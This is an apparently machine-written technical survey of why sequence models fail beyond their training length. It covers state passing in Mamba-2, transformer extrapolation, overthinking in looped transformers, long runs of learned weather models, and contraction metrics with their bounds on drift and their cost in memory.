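A system whose state is a single number shows why this matters. Let $h_t = ah_{t-1} + x_t$, where each input is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. With $a = 0.99$, the standard deviation of the state levels off at about 7.1 and reaches 93% of that value after 100 steps. Training on a few hundred steps therefore covers nearly all the states that a million-step run will produce. With $a = 1$, the standard deviation grows as $\sqrt{t}$, from 45 at step 2,048 to 91 at step 8,192, and no finite training length covers the states that come later. If every state of the $a = 0.99$ system were 1,000 times larger, both in training and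 afterwards, training would cover the later states just as well.

### Four ways to change the starting state

If the hypothesis is right, training on short texts should be enough as long as the starting states resemble attainable ones. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training the released Mamba-2 models on 2,048-token texts for 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training budget, with four kinds of starting state.

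- *Random noise* draws every number in the state independently from the same bell curve.
- *Fitted noise* also draws the numbers independently, but matches the mean and variance of each part of the state to the final states seen during training.
- *State passing* starts each text from the final state of an unrelated text. One time in ten it starts from zero, so that the model still works without earlier context.
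- *Truncated BPTT with a carried state* works through a long text in order and never resets the state between windows.

| Starting state | 370M weights | 780M weights | 1.3B weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement | No success | No success |
| Fitted noise | Large improvement | Large improvement | No success |
| State passing | Works to 32k tokens | Works to 32k tokens | Works to 32k tokens |
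| Truncated BPTT, carried state | Works to 32k tokens | Works to 32k tokens | Works to 32k tokens |

Performance improved as the starting states became more realistic. The numbers in a real state depend on one another, unlike those in independent noise, and Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suspect that these dependencies are stronger in large models.

State passing can train a model on states much older than its training window. If each final state passes to the next batch, with a reset one time in ten, a state has on average been through about 10 texts, or 20,000 tokens, even though each window is only 2,048 tokens long.

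Changing the forward states was enough to repair this failure, and none of the four methods sends gradients back any further than before. Gradient bias therefore cannot be the main cause.

After 500 training steps with state passing, about 0.1% of the original training budget, models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens generalized to 128,000. The method also worked for GLA, for the original Mamba (with 1,000 steps) and for another recurrent model, RWKV-v6.

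Good perplexity does not prove that a model uses distant information, because a model that ignored everything beyond the last 2,048 tokens could also achieve it. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore tested *passkey retrieval*, in which the model must repeat a five-digit number hidden in a long filler text. After 1,000 training steps on this task, with 2,048-token texts and fitted noise, the 780M model retrieved the number perfectly from 256,000-token texts. However, the filler repeats a few sentences, so the model has little else to remember.

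Copying an arbitrary sequence is harder. A small Mamba-2 trained on sequences of 50 to 100 characters copied 27% of characters correctly at length 300, three times its longest training sequence. State passing during training raised this to 47%, but results varied more between runs.

### Forgetting too little or too much

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to a state that is too large for the length of its training texts. At each step, Mamba-2 multiplies its old state by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 and adds new information. Stored tokens interfere with one another as they accumulate, so the model has to forget old ones. If the state is large enough to hold a whole training text without much interference, the model never learns to forget.

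In one layer of a trained Mamba-2, three units retained over 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, the contribution would take about 2.7 million tokens to fall to 37%. Past 16,000 tokens, the models often failed to recall even very recent information, which suggests overload rather than ordinary forgetting.

The layers in this example are contracting, meaning that if two runs give a layer the same inputs, the factor $\alpha_t < 1$ brings their states in that layer closer together at every step. The model still fails on long texts because contraction does not ensure that the rest of the network handles the resulting states correctly.

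Chen and colleagues partly repaired the models without further training. They multiplied $\alpha_t$ by 0.9999 at every step and reduced the new information to 75% of its original size, which improved predictions on long texts but worsened them on short ones. They also trained models of different sizes on texts of up to 256,000 tokens to find the shortest training length at which a model learns to forget. This length grew linearly with state size, by about 5,200 tokens for every million numbers in the state.

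By that formula, the 370M model would need training texts of roughly 60,000 tokens, but state passing fixed it with texts of 2,048 tokens. The two results are compatible if the passed states already contain information from many earlier texts, because the model then has to learn to forget it even when each training text is short.

Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, could not reproduce the effect of state size. They trained Mamba to reconstruct drawings of characters from small image patches. Reconstructions were best with about twice as many patches as in training and collapsed beyond about four times as many, whatever the state size. They used the original Mamba with small states, so their result does not rule out overload in Mamba-2, whose states are much larger.

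Their experiments suggest that the models learn strategies suited to a particular sequence length. When they switched images midway through a sequence, a model trained on up to 1,024 patches replaced the old image much faster than one trained on up to 4,096. Models trained on longer sequences also did slightly worse on short ones. Telling the model the sequence length at the start improved performance across the range of training lengths.

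In *DeciMamba*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite diagnosis from Chen and colleagues. They found that early tokens faded too quickly in the original Mamba's long-range layers when texts were longer than those in training. Their method ranks tokens by how strongly each updates the state and skips the lowest-ranked ones in those layers, which extends the usable length without retraining.

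A model may need both slow and fast forgetting. In *SpectralShift*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design. They counted the directions of its state that keep at least 37% of their content over a given distance. Adjusting the forgetting rates raised this count from 1,036 to 1,308 at a distance of about 6,500 tokens, and the average retrieval score rose from 8.6 to 32.9. Their method also keeps many fast-fading directions so the model can still clear its state when the topic changes. Models without decay can fail badly. In *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026), a standard DeltaNet collapsed past its training range, while a version with added decay stayed nearly stable.

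Wang attributes the failure to starting training from a zero state. A simple state-space model represents the influence of past inputs as a sum of fading exponentials. Training fits this sum only up to delay $T$, but a longer run also depends on its values at longer delays. A change of variables turns the problem into extending a polynomial beyond the interval on which it was fitted, which is unreliable. Carrying the state over between training windows exposes the model to longer delays.

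With this change, a small Mamba trained on windows of 32 tokens worked on sequences of 32,768, while the version with zero starting states failed beyond 1,024. Carrying the state also made training unstable for a 140M model of another type, and it made models do worse when the test text did not continue the text that had produced their state. State passing deals with this second problem by using unrelated texts and occasional resets.

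### The transformer record

A transformer compares each token with all earlier tokens, an operation called *attention*. It also needs information about each token's position, which most models supply with a *position encoding*. The common rotary encoding, for example, rotates a token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on its position. Past the training length, the model computes attention over positions and distances that did not occur in training.

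*Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares language models trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Within that length, all of them found a hidden fact almost perfectly. At 2,000 tokens, the model with rotary attention succeeded 12% of the time and a recurrent version, Mamba, 76%. At 16,000 tokens, the rates fell to 0% and 22%.

The result depends on the position encoding. Ben-Kish and colleagues summarize earlier work in which the original sinusoidal encoding and the rotary encoding both extrapolated poorly. Penalizing attention in proportion to distance helped, and on some tasks so did leaving out position encodings. Rathjens and colleagues tested a transformer that had seen every position encoding during training. Its image reconstructions did not deteriorate when it received far more patches than in training.

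Position encodings are only one cause. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) found that longer training also damages extrapolation in transformers. Its 400M model, trained on 2,000-token texts, did best on longer texts after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Weight decay, which keeps weights small and normally reduces overfitting, sped up the decline.

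*Dropout*, which sets a random share of internal values to zero during training, had the opposite effect. Vasylenko and colleagues took SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights trained on 4,000-token texts, and limited most of its attention layers to a 4,000-token window. With this change alone, the model found no needles at 8,000 tokens. After further training at the same length with suitably placed dropout, it found all of them at up to 256,000 tokens. Mamba-2 also improved, from 0% to 100% at eight times its training length.

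This repair is less complete than needle tests suggest. On RULER, a broader set of long-text tasks, the repaired SmolLM3 scored 50.6 at 8,000 tokens and 25.5 at 32,000. Its score at the original 4,000 tokens fell from 83.5 to 74.1.

Whether a model works past its training length depends strongly on the task. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) summarizes evidence that larger models and more training examples often do not improve performance on longer inputs, even though both reliably lower the loss. In the binary addition tests in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), ordinary transformers fit the training lengths but degraded sharply on longer numbers. Some looped transformers remained accurate far beyond the training range, while others with a different random starting point failed soon after it. The standard deviation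 of accuracy on longer numbers was below 0.01 for the ordinary models and around 0.1 for the looped ones.

Good performance within the training lengths therefore does not show which rule a model has learned. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) makes the same point about recurrent models that must track a changing state, for which a solution specific to the training lengths can look as good as a general one.

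### Provable bounds for transformers

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives the first bounds on how long training sequences must be for certain transformers to generalize to all lengths. Earlier theory showed that a finite threshold exists but did not establish its size. The proofs cover simplified cases, including two-layer transformers, and rely on a condition called *simulation*, which means that the model's internal behavior on a long sequence must be reproducible on some shorter sequence from training. More complex tasks need longer and richer training data.

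Like the unexplored states hypothesis, this condition requires that a long run produce nothing essentially new. Izzo and colleagues prove that their condition is enough, while the evidence for the hypothesis is experimental.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* studies a general learning procedure rather than the details of gradient descent, because gradient-based training is so hard to analyze. Such a bound shows how much data could identify the right rule, but not that ordinary training will find it. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) extends the theory to deeper models with fixed numerical precision. It finds that, for a fixed total number of training tokens, using longer examples can sometimes be exponentially more efficient than using more of them.

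### When extra loops make the answer worse

Looped transformers can run for more loops than they did in training. The extra loops can help with harder problems, but too many often make the answer worse, a failure called *overthinking*.

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) studies this on graph problems, where a model must decide whether a path connects two points. Each loop passes information further along the graph, so longer paths need more loops. But each extra loop also acts on any error left at the training depth. As a result, extra loops help within an *extrapolation window* and hurt performance beyond it.

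Feeding the original input back in at every loop reduces overthinking. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work which found that a large language model with this feedback also needed normalization, and that its performance still levelled off beyond the trained number of loops. Other stable models with input feedback failed on unfamiliar problems, where they settled on answers that could be wrong.

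Another remedy pushes the state toward a *fixed point*, a state that further loops leave unchanged. This suits problems with a single final answer. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that it is the wrong target for tasks such as simulating a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that keeps changing by a fixed rule, because a model that settled at a fixed point would stop computing. The scaling method developed for fixed points still helped on this task. A model that used the method and was trained on multi-step runs worked to depth 60 from every random starting point tested, and it contracted faster than any other model in the comparison.

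Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can also run past their training length. For example, a model does this if it writes 50,000 tokens after reinforcement learning that limited outputs to 16,000. A reasoning model's state is its growing context, while a looped model overwrites a hidden state of fixed size, so overthinking in looped models is only an analogy for what happens in these runs.

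### Weather simulators that run for years

Learned weather models are an encouraging contrast. They typically learn to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead and make longer forecasts by using each output as the next input. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine of them for two simulated years, or 2,920 six-hour steps.

They counted a *blow-up* when the highest or lowest value of a variable anywhere on the globe began to grow exponentially. They also recorded when large-scale patterns stopped following the seasons. The table gives the earliest day on which either happened in any variable they checked.

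| Model | First blow-up | First loss of seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None in 2 years | None in 2 years |
| SFNO | None in 2 years | None in 2 years |
| DLESyM (two variables) | None in 2 years | None in 2 years |
| Pangu | None in 2 years | Day 181 |
| GraphCast | Day 274 | Day 107 |
| GenCast | Day 71 | Day 79 |
| AIFS | Day 16 | Day 377 |
| FuXi | Day 10 | Day 56 |
| FourCastNet | Day 8 | Day 60 |

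Pangu's output never diverged, but it settled into a state with no seasonal cycle, probably because the model does not receive the date as an input.

In GraphCast and AIFS, the trouble began as excess energy at small spatial scales and then spread to larger ones. Lehmann and colleagues tested how models handle such disturbances by adding random noise to the starting weather. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and returned to realistic weather, though SFNO diverged when the noise was ten times stronger. Aurora even recovered when it started from a picture of a cat. In GraphCast, the difference between the noisy and clean runs grew exponentially.

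Aurora and SFNO produced different, realistic sequences of weather when started from different random noise, so removing noise did not make the runs converge. The models are therefore stable in that they stay within a realistic range of states, even though nearby runs separate. Drift from a reference run would be a poor measure here, since real weather is also unpredictable beyond a few weeks. For climate, the important test is whether the statistics stay right.

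The date input keeps Aurora and AIFS in step with the seasons. When Lehmann and colleagues supplied January weather with a June date, both models' forecasts shifted to June-like conditions within days. A small Aurora trained without dates stayed stable but lost its seasonal cycle. Changing its attention windows, normalization and number of atmospheric levels had little effect on stability, so no single design choice explains the stability.

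The training data may also help. A weather model's training examples start from the real atmosphere, which has been running for a very long time, so they already sample the states that an accurate long run would visit. A language model's training texts start from an empty state. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because all nine weather models learned from the same historical record and five of them blew up.

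Models built for climate can run much longer. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports 1,000-year runs, or about 1.46 million six-hour steps, in which the average amount of water in the atmosphere drifted by less than 0.2%. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems* (2025), every generative model tested stayed stable for a simulated century. Stability can also depend on the starting point. Lehmann and colleagues cite earlier results in which NeuralGCM, another climate model, completed 40-year runs from only 22 of 37 starting conditions.

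The 1,000-year runs were a favorable case because they repeated the same yearly cycle of outside conditions, such as those of 1991 to 2020. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) explains that learned simulators of sufficiently hard problems eventually diverge, but long stable runs are possible when the true system is periodic or keeps the same statistics over time. A warming climate meets neither condition, and *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) treats robustness to such a change as a separate requirement from stability. An agent working on a long project also moves into new conditions, partly through its own actions.

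### Measured repairs and proved stability

*Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (2026) notes that the usual methods for stabilizing long simulator runs improve behavior in practice but lack a formal guarantee. It introduces a simulator with a guarantee of stability, proved using a probabilistic analogue of a Lyapunov function. The proof also covers outside influences on the system. It does not guarantee accurate simulated statistics, which the paper tests by experiment.

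The fixes for language models have no comparable proof. Failure past the training length is common, and a few hundred extra training steps often fix it, but the evidence covers only the lengths tested. State passing produced good perplexity up to 128,000 tokens. If the state distribution is still changing slowly at that point, the model could fail at a million tokens for the same reason the original model failed soon after 2,048.

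## How contraction metrics bound drift, and what they cost in memory

Tests at particular lengths cannot rule out failure at longer ones. A proof can, if it relies on a property of single steps. The simplest such property is that each step multiplies the distance between two runs by at most a factor $\lambda$ below 1. Many stable systems lack this property under ordinary straight-line distance, because some steps push two runs apart before later steps bring them together. A *contraction metric* is a different measure of distance, chosen so that any two runs under the same input get closer at every step.

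Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine set out contraction analysis for nonlinear systems in 1998. It gives an explicit bound on drift for runs of any length. But contraction also limits how long a system can retain information about its inputs, which is a serious drawback in long runs.

### Measuring distance with a matrix

A *positive definite* matrix $M$ is a symmetric matrix for which $v^\top M v$ is positive for every nonzero vector $v$. Each such matrix defines a length,

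$$\|v\|_M = \sqrt{v^\top M v}.$$

If $M$ is the identity matrix, this is ordinary length. If $M$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 100, a difference in the second number of the state counts ten times as much as an equal difference in the first.

The system contracts in the metric $M$ with factor $\lambda < 1$ if its Jacobian $J$ satisfies the matrix inequality

$$J^\top M J \preceq \lambda^2 M$$

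at every state and for every input. The symbol $\preceq$ means that $v^\top J^\top M J v \le \lambda^2\, v^\top M v$ for every vector $v$. A small difference $v$ between two states becomes $Jv$ after one step. The left side is therefore its squared length after the step, and the right side is $\lambda^2$ times its squared length before.

States that are far apart also converge. One step shrinks each small difference along the straight line between them, so the line becomes a curve at most $\lambda$ times as long. The two new states are the ends of this curve, so the distance between them cannot exceed its length.

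The matrix $M$ may also vary from state to state. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the condition for this case, where the $M$ on the left is taken at the new state and the $M$ on the right at the old one. The distance between two states is then the length of the shortest path between them, as on a curved surface.

Revay and Manchester (2019), in *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain why contraction suits recurrent networks better than many older stability results. Contraction applies to every pair of runs, so it can be used without knowing in advance which run new inputs will produce. The older results often prove that a system returns to one resting point. Such a proof depends on a particular run and does not limit how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the input.

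### The bound on lasting drift

To turn a contraction metric into a bound on ordinary drift, we need to know how much the metric distorts distance. Suppose that $a\|v\| \le \|v\|_M \le b\|v\|$ for every vector $v$, and let $\kappa = b/a$. For the metric diag(1, 100), $a = 1$ and $b = 10$, so $\kappa = 10$.

A per-step error of ordinary size $\varepsilon$ has a size of at most $b\varepsilon$ in the metric. If $E_t$ is the drift measured in the metric, the basic error recursion becomes $E_{t+1} \le \lambda E_t + b\varepsilon$. For a run that starts on the reference, this gives $E_T \le b\varepsilon(1-\lambda^T)/(1-\lambda)$. Converting back to ordinary distance means dividing by $a$:

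$$e_T \le \kappa\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\lambda^T}{1-\lambda} \le \frac{\kappa\varepsilon}{1-\lambda}.$$

If the two runs start a distance $e_0$ apart, this initial gap adds at most $\kappa\lambda^T e_0$, which shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows. Tsukamoto and colleagues prove the same bound for metrics that vary with the state.

This bound assumes that $\varepsilon$ stays the same however far the system drifts. Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control*, relax the assumption for a learned controller whose error partly grows with distance from the target run. They work in continuous time, but the argument carries over. If the per-step error is at most $\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1 e_t$, the lasting drift is at most

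$$\frac{\kappa\varepsilon_0}{1-\lambda-\kappa\varepsilon_1},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. An error that grows in unfamiliar states therefore uses up part of the contraction, and a large $\kappa$ makes this worse. The limit on the controller's error is an assumption in their theorem, and it only has to hold on a bounded set of states. If a run leaves that set, the bound no longer applies.

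### A two-number example

Consider the system $h_t = Wh_{t-1} + x_t$ with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix stretches some vectors by a factor of 2.12, so the system does not contract in ordinary distance. It does contract in the metric diag(1, 100), with $\lambda = 0.61$. The table shows two runs whose starting states differ by one unit in the second coordinate.

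| Step | Difference between the runs | Ordinary length | Length in the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 2.06 | 5.39 |
| 2 | (2, 0.25) | 2.02 | 3.20 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.125) | 1.51 | 1.95 |
| 4 | (1, 0.063) | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 5 | (0.625, 0.031) | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The second number feeds strongly into the first, so a difference in the second causes a larger difference in the first at the next step. Giving the second number more weight in the metric accounts for this growth in advance.

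With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 10$, the drift stays below $0.1/0.39$, or about 0.26, for a run of any length. A constant error of 0.01 in the worst direction produces a drift of only 0.085, about a third of the bound. If the error also grows with drift, the drift still has a bound as long as the growth rate $\varepsilon_1$ is below 0.039. At $\varepsilon_1 = 0.02$, the bound doubles to 0.53.

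The result also holds for the network $h_t = \tanh(Wh_{t-1} + x_t)$. The tanh multiplies each row of $W$ by a slope between 0 and 1, which cannot lengthen the vector $W$ produces when the metric is diagonal. This argument fails for a metric with off-diagonal entries.

The choice of metric affects both $\lambda$ and $\kappa$:

| Metric | λ | κ | Bound on drift for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | 2.12 | 1 | None |
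| diag(1, 25) | 0.74 | 5 | 0.19 |
| diag(1, 100) | 0.61 | 10 | 0.26 |
| diag(1, 10,000) | 0.51 | 100 | 2.04 |

The metric with the fastest contraction gives the worst finite bound, so the method Tsukamoto and colleagues describe for finding metrics minimizes the bound on lasting error instead of optimizing $\lambda$ alone.

Checking only a matrix's eigenvalues is a common shortcut that does not prove stability when the matrix changes between steps. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix scales the vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. Both eigenvalues of $W$ are 0.5, which proves stability if every step uses $W$. But if the input makes the system alternate between $W$ and its transpose, which has the same eigenvalues, some differences grow by a factor of 4.49 every two steps. No single metric shows contraction for both matrices. *RNNs of RNNs* (Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine,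 2021) points out that several machine learning papers made the continuous-time version of this mistake when they claimed to prove stability.

### Building contraction into a network

The simplest way to impose contraction is to correct the weights during training. After each update, Miller and Hardt calculated the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions, and lowered any that had reached 1. Keeping every singular value below 1 guarantees contraction in ordinary distance. Kozachkov and colleagues trace this condition to 2001 work on echo state networks, which are recurrent networks whose internal weights stay fixed. They date its extension to diagonal metrics to 2006.

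Clipping singular values excludes many stable networks, including the example above. Revay and Manchester give a similar case with a maximum stretch of 1.44 that contracts in the metric diag(1, 10). They therefore trained the weights and the metric together. The inequality multiplies the unknown weights by the unknown metric, so the set of allowed combinations is not *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two allowed combinations can pass through forbidden ones. Revay and Manchester rewrote the network in an equivalent form for which the set is convex.

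They compared the methods on a simulated system, using networks with two layers of 60 units. Clipping singular values made training much harder, but the constraint with a trainable metric did not. They also predicted the joint angles of a walking person's left leg from the movements of the other limbs, using 64 units per layer. Their networks were more accurate than the clipped ones in almost every case. Some of the unconstrained networks became unstable and produced unbounded errors.

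Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, went further and removed the constraint from training. In a *recurrent equilibrium network* (REN), each step has the form

$$h_{t+1} = Ah_t + B_1w_t + B_2x_t + b_h, \qquad w_t = \sigma(Dw_t + Ch_t + Ex_t + b_w),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function such as tanh applied to each number. The vector $w_t$ appears on both sides of the second equation, so the network has to solve for it at every step. In the simpler *acyclic* version, each number in $w_t$ depends only on earlier ones, and the network can calculate them in order.

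Revay and colleagues constructed a formula that converts any list of real numbers into the weights of a contracting REN. Standard methods such as Adam can adjust the list during training, and the network remains contracting throughout. A one-parameter analogue is the system $h_t = \tanh(\theta)\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, which contracts for every real $\theta$ because $\tanh(\theta)$ lies between −1 and 1. RENs can represent all stable linear systems and all previously known sets of contracting recurrent networks, so this approach excludes far fewer models than clipping.

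Another version adds variables that make the conditions on the weights and the stability certificate jointly convex, according to the survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025). Training must then satisfy a matrix inequality throughout, which Revay and colleagues consider too slow for large models. The inequality also ensures that the equation for $w_t$ has exactly one solution, according to the tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021).

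*Statistical Learning of Contractive Dynamical Representations for Composite Adaptive Control* (2026) uses a similar construction for a network that predicts disturbances acting on a controlled machine. The network's state changes continuously at a rate that depends on a matrix $A = S + K$. Whatever the weights are, $S$ shrinks the difference between any two states at a rate of at least $\beta$. $K$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is $-K$, so it rotates differences without changing their length, and the network can learn any amount of rotation and still contract.

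### Connecting contracting networks

Connecting parts that are each stable alone can make a large system unstable. But if one contracting system feeds another through a one-way connection of limited strength, the combination also contracts, and Tsukamoto and colleagues give bounds on its drift.

The drift can still grow much larger along the chain. Suppose two systems each have $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and the second receives the state of the first as input with strength 1. The first system's lasting drift is at most 0.1. This adds to the second system's own per-step error, so its drift is bounded by $(0.01 + 0.1)/0.1 = 1.1$. A third system in the chain could drift by up to 11.1. Proving that a deep stack of recurrent layers contracts therefore doesn't by itself show that its drift is small.

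Two-way connections need a balance between the directions. Kozachkov and colleagues give each pair of subnetworks connections that cancel when they calculate the growth of the total distance: whatever subnetwork A adds to it through B, subnetwork B removes through A. If each subnetwork has its own metric $M_i$, the connection from $j$ to $i$ is

$$L_{ij} = B_{ij} - M_i^{-1}B_{ji}^\top M_j,$$

and training can choose the matrices $B_{ij}$ freely. The result holds for networks in continuous time.

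They tested this design on image classification, feeding in each image one pixel at a time. Their best network had 16 subnetworks of 32 units and about 130,000 trainable weights. The weights inside each subnetwork were random and fixed, and training adjusted only the input and output layers and the connections between subnetworks. The table gives the best accuracy on handwritten digits with their pixels in scrambled order and on small color photographs.

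| Model | Trainable weights | Scrambled digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozachkov and colleagues' network | 130,000 | 96.94% | 65.72% |
| LSTM | 68,000 | 92.7% | 59.7% |
| S4, a state-space model | 7.9 million | 98.7% | 91.13% |

The balanced connections mattered for accuracy as well as for the proof. When Kozachkov and colleagues removed the balance constraint from a version with 24 subnetworks, accuracy on the scrambled digits fell from 96.7% to 47.0%.

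S4's large lead on photographs does not isolate the effect of contraction, because S4 has about 60 times as many trainable weights. Its recurrence is also linear, and stable linear recurrences can satisfy a contraction condition too.

### Learning a metric and then verifying it

The methods above apply to networks designed for contraction. For an existing system, such as a robot with a finished controller, engineers have to find a metric. A *neural contraction metric* is a neural network that maps each state to its matrix $M$. A low training error does not prove contraction, because the inequality could still fail at an untested state.

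Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, added a proof that the contraction condition holds. They first found an *invariant set*, a set of states the system cannot leave once inside. They then used gradient ascent to find examples where the condition failed, and trained the metric on them. Finally, they checked the condition for all pairs of nearby states in the set using α,β-CROWN, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a whole region.

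Their condition compares pairs of states directly instead of using the Jacobian, so it allows controllers with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. It also avoids the common method of checking matrix inequalities through determinants, which requires $2^n - 1$ determinants for a system with $n$ state variables.

| System | Share of region certified with neural metric | With constant metric | Verification time |
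|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 33.7% | 109 seconds |
| Polynomial system | 92.8% | 13.8% | 290 seconds |
| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31.3% | 62 seconds |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 88.6% | None | 5.8 hours |

The "region" is the largest set on which Li and colleagues had already proved that the system settles at its resting point. The pendulum result gave the first formally verified contraction metric for a system in which a neural network acts on the full state.

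All four systems have only two state variables, whereas the 370M Mamba-2 language model has about 12 million. Building contraction into a network scales to far larger states than verifying it afterwards, but it only works when the designer controls the system's equations.

Li and colleagues also advise against strongly regularizing the metric, because this pushes it toward ordinary distance, in which contraction is harder to achieve. Lighter regularization helps to prove that runs converge, but it is risky for bounding drift because a freely varying metric can have a very large $\kappa$.

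### Contracting estimators on real robots

Researchers have recently applied contracting networks to robots. In *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026) study networks that estimate a hidden physical state from a stream of observations. They prove that suitable weights exist for any desired accuracy if the observations and their rates of change determine the state, and the network is large enough and meets a technical condition. They do not prove that training finds those weights.

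They built a two-layer contracting network modeled on the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, to correct a mobile robot's motion measurements, which come from sources such as wheel sensors. They tested it on 27 km of driving in four buildings. It was more accurate than an ordinary two-layer GRU with a hidden size of 128, and its results varied much less across five training runs.

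The ordinary GRU also learned to contract. When Andrieu and colleagues started two copies from different states and gave them the same inputs, the copies converged in all 20 trials. They suggest that contraction emerges in well-trained sequence models, but the evidence comes from a single task, and 20 trials cannot establish contraction for every state and input.

Faster forgetting also had a drawback when Andrieu and colleagues simulated an oscillator with an unknown parameter. They varied a setting that speeds up all of the network's internal dynamics. Raising it to about 2 reduced the error, but raising it further increased the error at every size of the output network. This is consistent with their theory that faster dynamics make the physical state harder to read out.

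Contraction describes how the effect of a network's starting state fades when the inputs are the same. In *BoBDeLaN*, Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues (2026) treat sensitivity to different inputs as a separate property and bound both. They used a REN with a 10-number state to infer what load a robot arm was carrying, and limited the network's *gain* to 0.5, so over any number of steps, the total size of the change in its output is at most half that of the change in its input.

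Schulze and colleagues compared the REN with an LSTM that used the same input filter, on a real robot arm that picked up two dumbbells. Without added disturbances, the LSTM's position error was 45% of that of a standard controller without learned corrections, and the REN's was 78%. When the researchers added oscillating disturbances to the measurements, the LSTM's velocity error rose from 149% to 665% of the standard controller's, while the REN's rose from 88% to 116%.

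Schulze and colleagues state that their bounds do not guarantee the stability of the arm and its controller together, because the two form a closed loop. Calculating the gain around the loop can help. In the system $h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + 0.5x_t$, a constant change in the input eventually changes the state by five times as much, so the gain is 5. If the environment returns 0.1 times the state as input, the loop gain is $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, and a loop gain below 1 guarantees stability. If it returns 0.4 times the state, as in the earlier example of a diverging loop, the loop gain is 2 and this test no longer guarantees stability. The test also requires a gain for the environment, which nobody has for most environments outside engineering.

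### Why contraction limits memory

Miller and Hardt proved that a contracting recurrent network behaves almost like a model with a fixed window of recent inputs. Compare the full network with a copy that starts from a zero state $k$ steps ago and then receives the same inputs. Contraction shrinks the initial difference between them by $\lambda^k$. If the inputs have limited size, so that each can change the state by at most $B$, the state never exceeds $B/(1-\lambda)$. The two final states therefore differ by at most

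$$\frac{B\lambda^k}{1-\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.9$ and $B = 1$, everything that happened before a window of the last 66 steps changes the state by less than 0.01 in total. If the network contracts only in a metric with $\kappa = 10$, that effect can be ten times as large, but a window of 88 steps is enough to keep it below 0.01.

A similar result holds for training. Miller and Hardt compared the gradient of the full network with that of a copy restarted $K$ steps back, and showed that the difference is at most of order $K\lambda^K$. The factor $K$ appears because the restart changes the state at each of the last $K$ steps. A state $i$ steps before the end is wrong by about $\lambda^{K-i}$, and its effect on the final loss shrinks by a further factor of $\lambda^i$, so each step contributes an error of about $\lambda^K$. For $\lambda = 0.9$, $K\lambda^K$ is 3.5 at $K = 10$ and 0.003 at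 $K = 100$. The constant multiplying $K\lambda^K$ grows like $1/(1-\lambda)^2$, so systems with a long memory need a much longer window.

Small differences between gradients could still add up over many updates. Miller and Hardt proved that the two networks also make nearly the same predictions after $N$ training steps if $K$ grows in proportion to $\log N$. The proof requires a learning rate that falls as $1/t$, which is faster than usual, and they found stable systems that violate the bound when the learning rate is constant. The required window also depends on a constant of order $1/(1-\lambda)^3$, so it may be far longer than necessary in practice.

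These theorems make truncated training safe for contracting models, because the gradient that truncation drops is small. They also mean such a model cannot do well on a task that needs memory longer than its window.

### What stability cost in experiments

To measure how a stability constraint affects performance, Miller and Hardt trained ordinary recurrent networks (RNNs) and LSTMs on four tasks, then retrained them with the constraint. Lower is better for every measure in the table except the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

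| Task (measure) | RNN, unconstrained | RNN, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales (negative log-likelihood) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labeling words in travel queries (F1) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Next word, Wikitext-2 (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
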